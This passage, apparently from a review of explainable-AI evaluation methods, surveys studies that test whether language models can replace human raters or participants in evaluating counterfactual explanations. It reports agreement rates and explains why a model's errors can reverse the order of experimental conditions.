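Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether language models could replace human raters. They grouped the average ratings from the survey of 30 counterfactuals described earlier into low, medium and high, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Without special training, GPT-4 matched 58% to 63% of the human ratings, depending on which ratings the researchers tested it on. After training on part of the survey, the best models matched 85%. However, they could have seen people's ratings of the same counterfactuals for other qualities during training, and ratings of different qualities tend to correlate. When the test counterfactuals were entirely new, the best figure was 81%, but that test covered only six counterfactuals. The trained model matched 88% of the satisfaction ratings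 but only 50% of the ratings for trust, meaning belief that the suggested change would work.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three newer models rated counterfactuals for trustworthiness and coherence. Their ratings correlated weakly or negatively with people's, and the models mostly disagreed with each other. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) also found that models and people rated other kinds of explanation differently. So a model probably needs training on human ratings of the same kind before researchers can use it in place of human raters.

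Even if a language model's ratings of explanations matched human ratings perfectly, they would not show that an explanation helps people find errors, because human ratings themselves predict performance poorly. For example, suppose a bank has the wrong income on file for an applicant. People and models might all agree that "with £5,000 more income" is clear and feasible, but their agreement would not show whether the explanation leads the applicant to notice the wrong figure. A model rater could not notice the error itself, because it has no payslip to compare the figure with.

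### Language models as participants

Some researchers have language models do the participants' tasks. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven models to repeat the first of the 2023 experiments with the drink-driving and chemical-safety apps. They reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it had access to its earlier answers.

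Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on versions of five human studies. They asked only whether the models put the explanations in the same order as people did, since a model can get the scores wrong but the order right. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are people's average scores with two explanations, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ are the model's errors in reproducing them, the order is sure to survive when

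$$|\epsilon_A - \epsilon_B| < |\mu_A - \mu_B|$$

In Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 59.0% without explanations. If a language model standing in for them scored 10 points too high with counterfactuals and 12 points too high without explanations, its scores would be 73.6% and 71.0%, and counterfactuals would still be ahead. If the second error were 15 points, the model would score 74.0% without explanations, and the order would reverse. Explanations often change people's scores by only a few points, so a small difference between the model's errors can make the worse condition appear better.

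Kenny and colleagues report that the models generally tended towards the human order. But in a study where health professionals used explanations to improve a model, agreement was reliably positive for only five of the 14 models. The human order can also be partly noise. In the drink-driving experiment, the causal group's score didn't differ reliably from that of either other group. Kenny and colleagues replaced the real alcohol formula with invented rules and unnamed features, because the formula was probably in the models' training data. As a result, the models couldn't use the common sense about drinking that people relied on. Kenny and colleagues present their method as a complement to tests on people, not a replacement.

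A model's results can differ greatly from people's, as Hong and Roth found when they gave the prediction task to two language models as well as to their volunteers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The comparison is rough because the models saw explanations from three systems and people saw only GPT-4's. The models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people answered, the model's guesses matched theirs about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.
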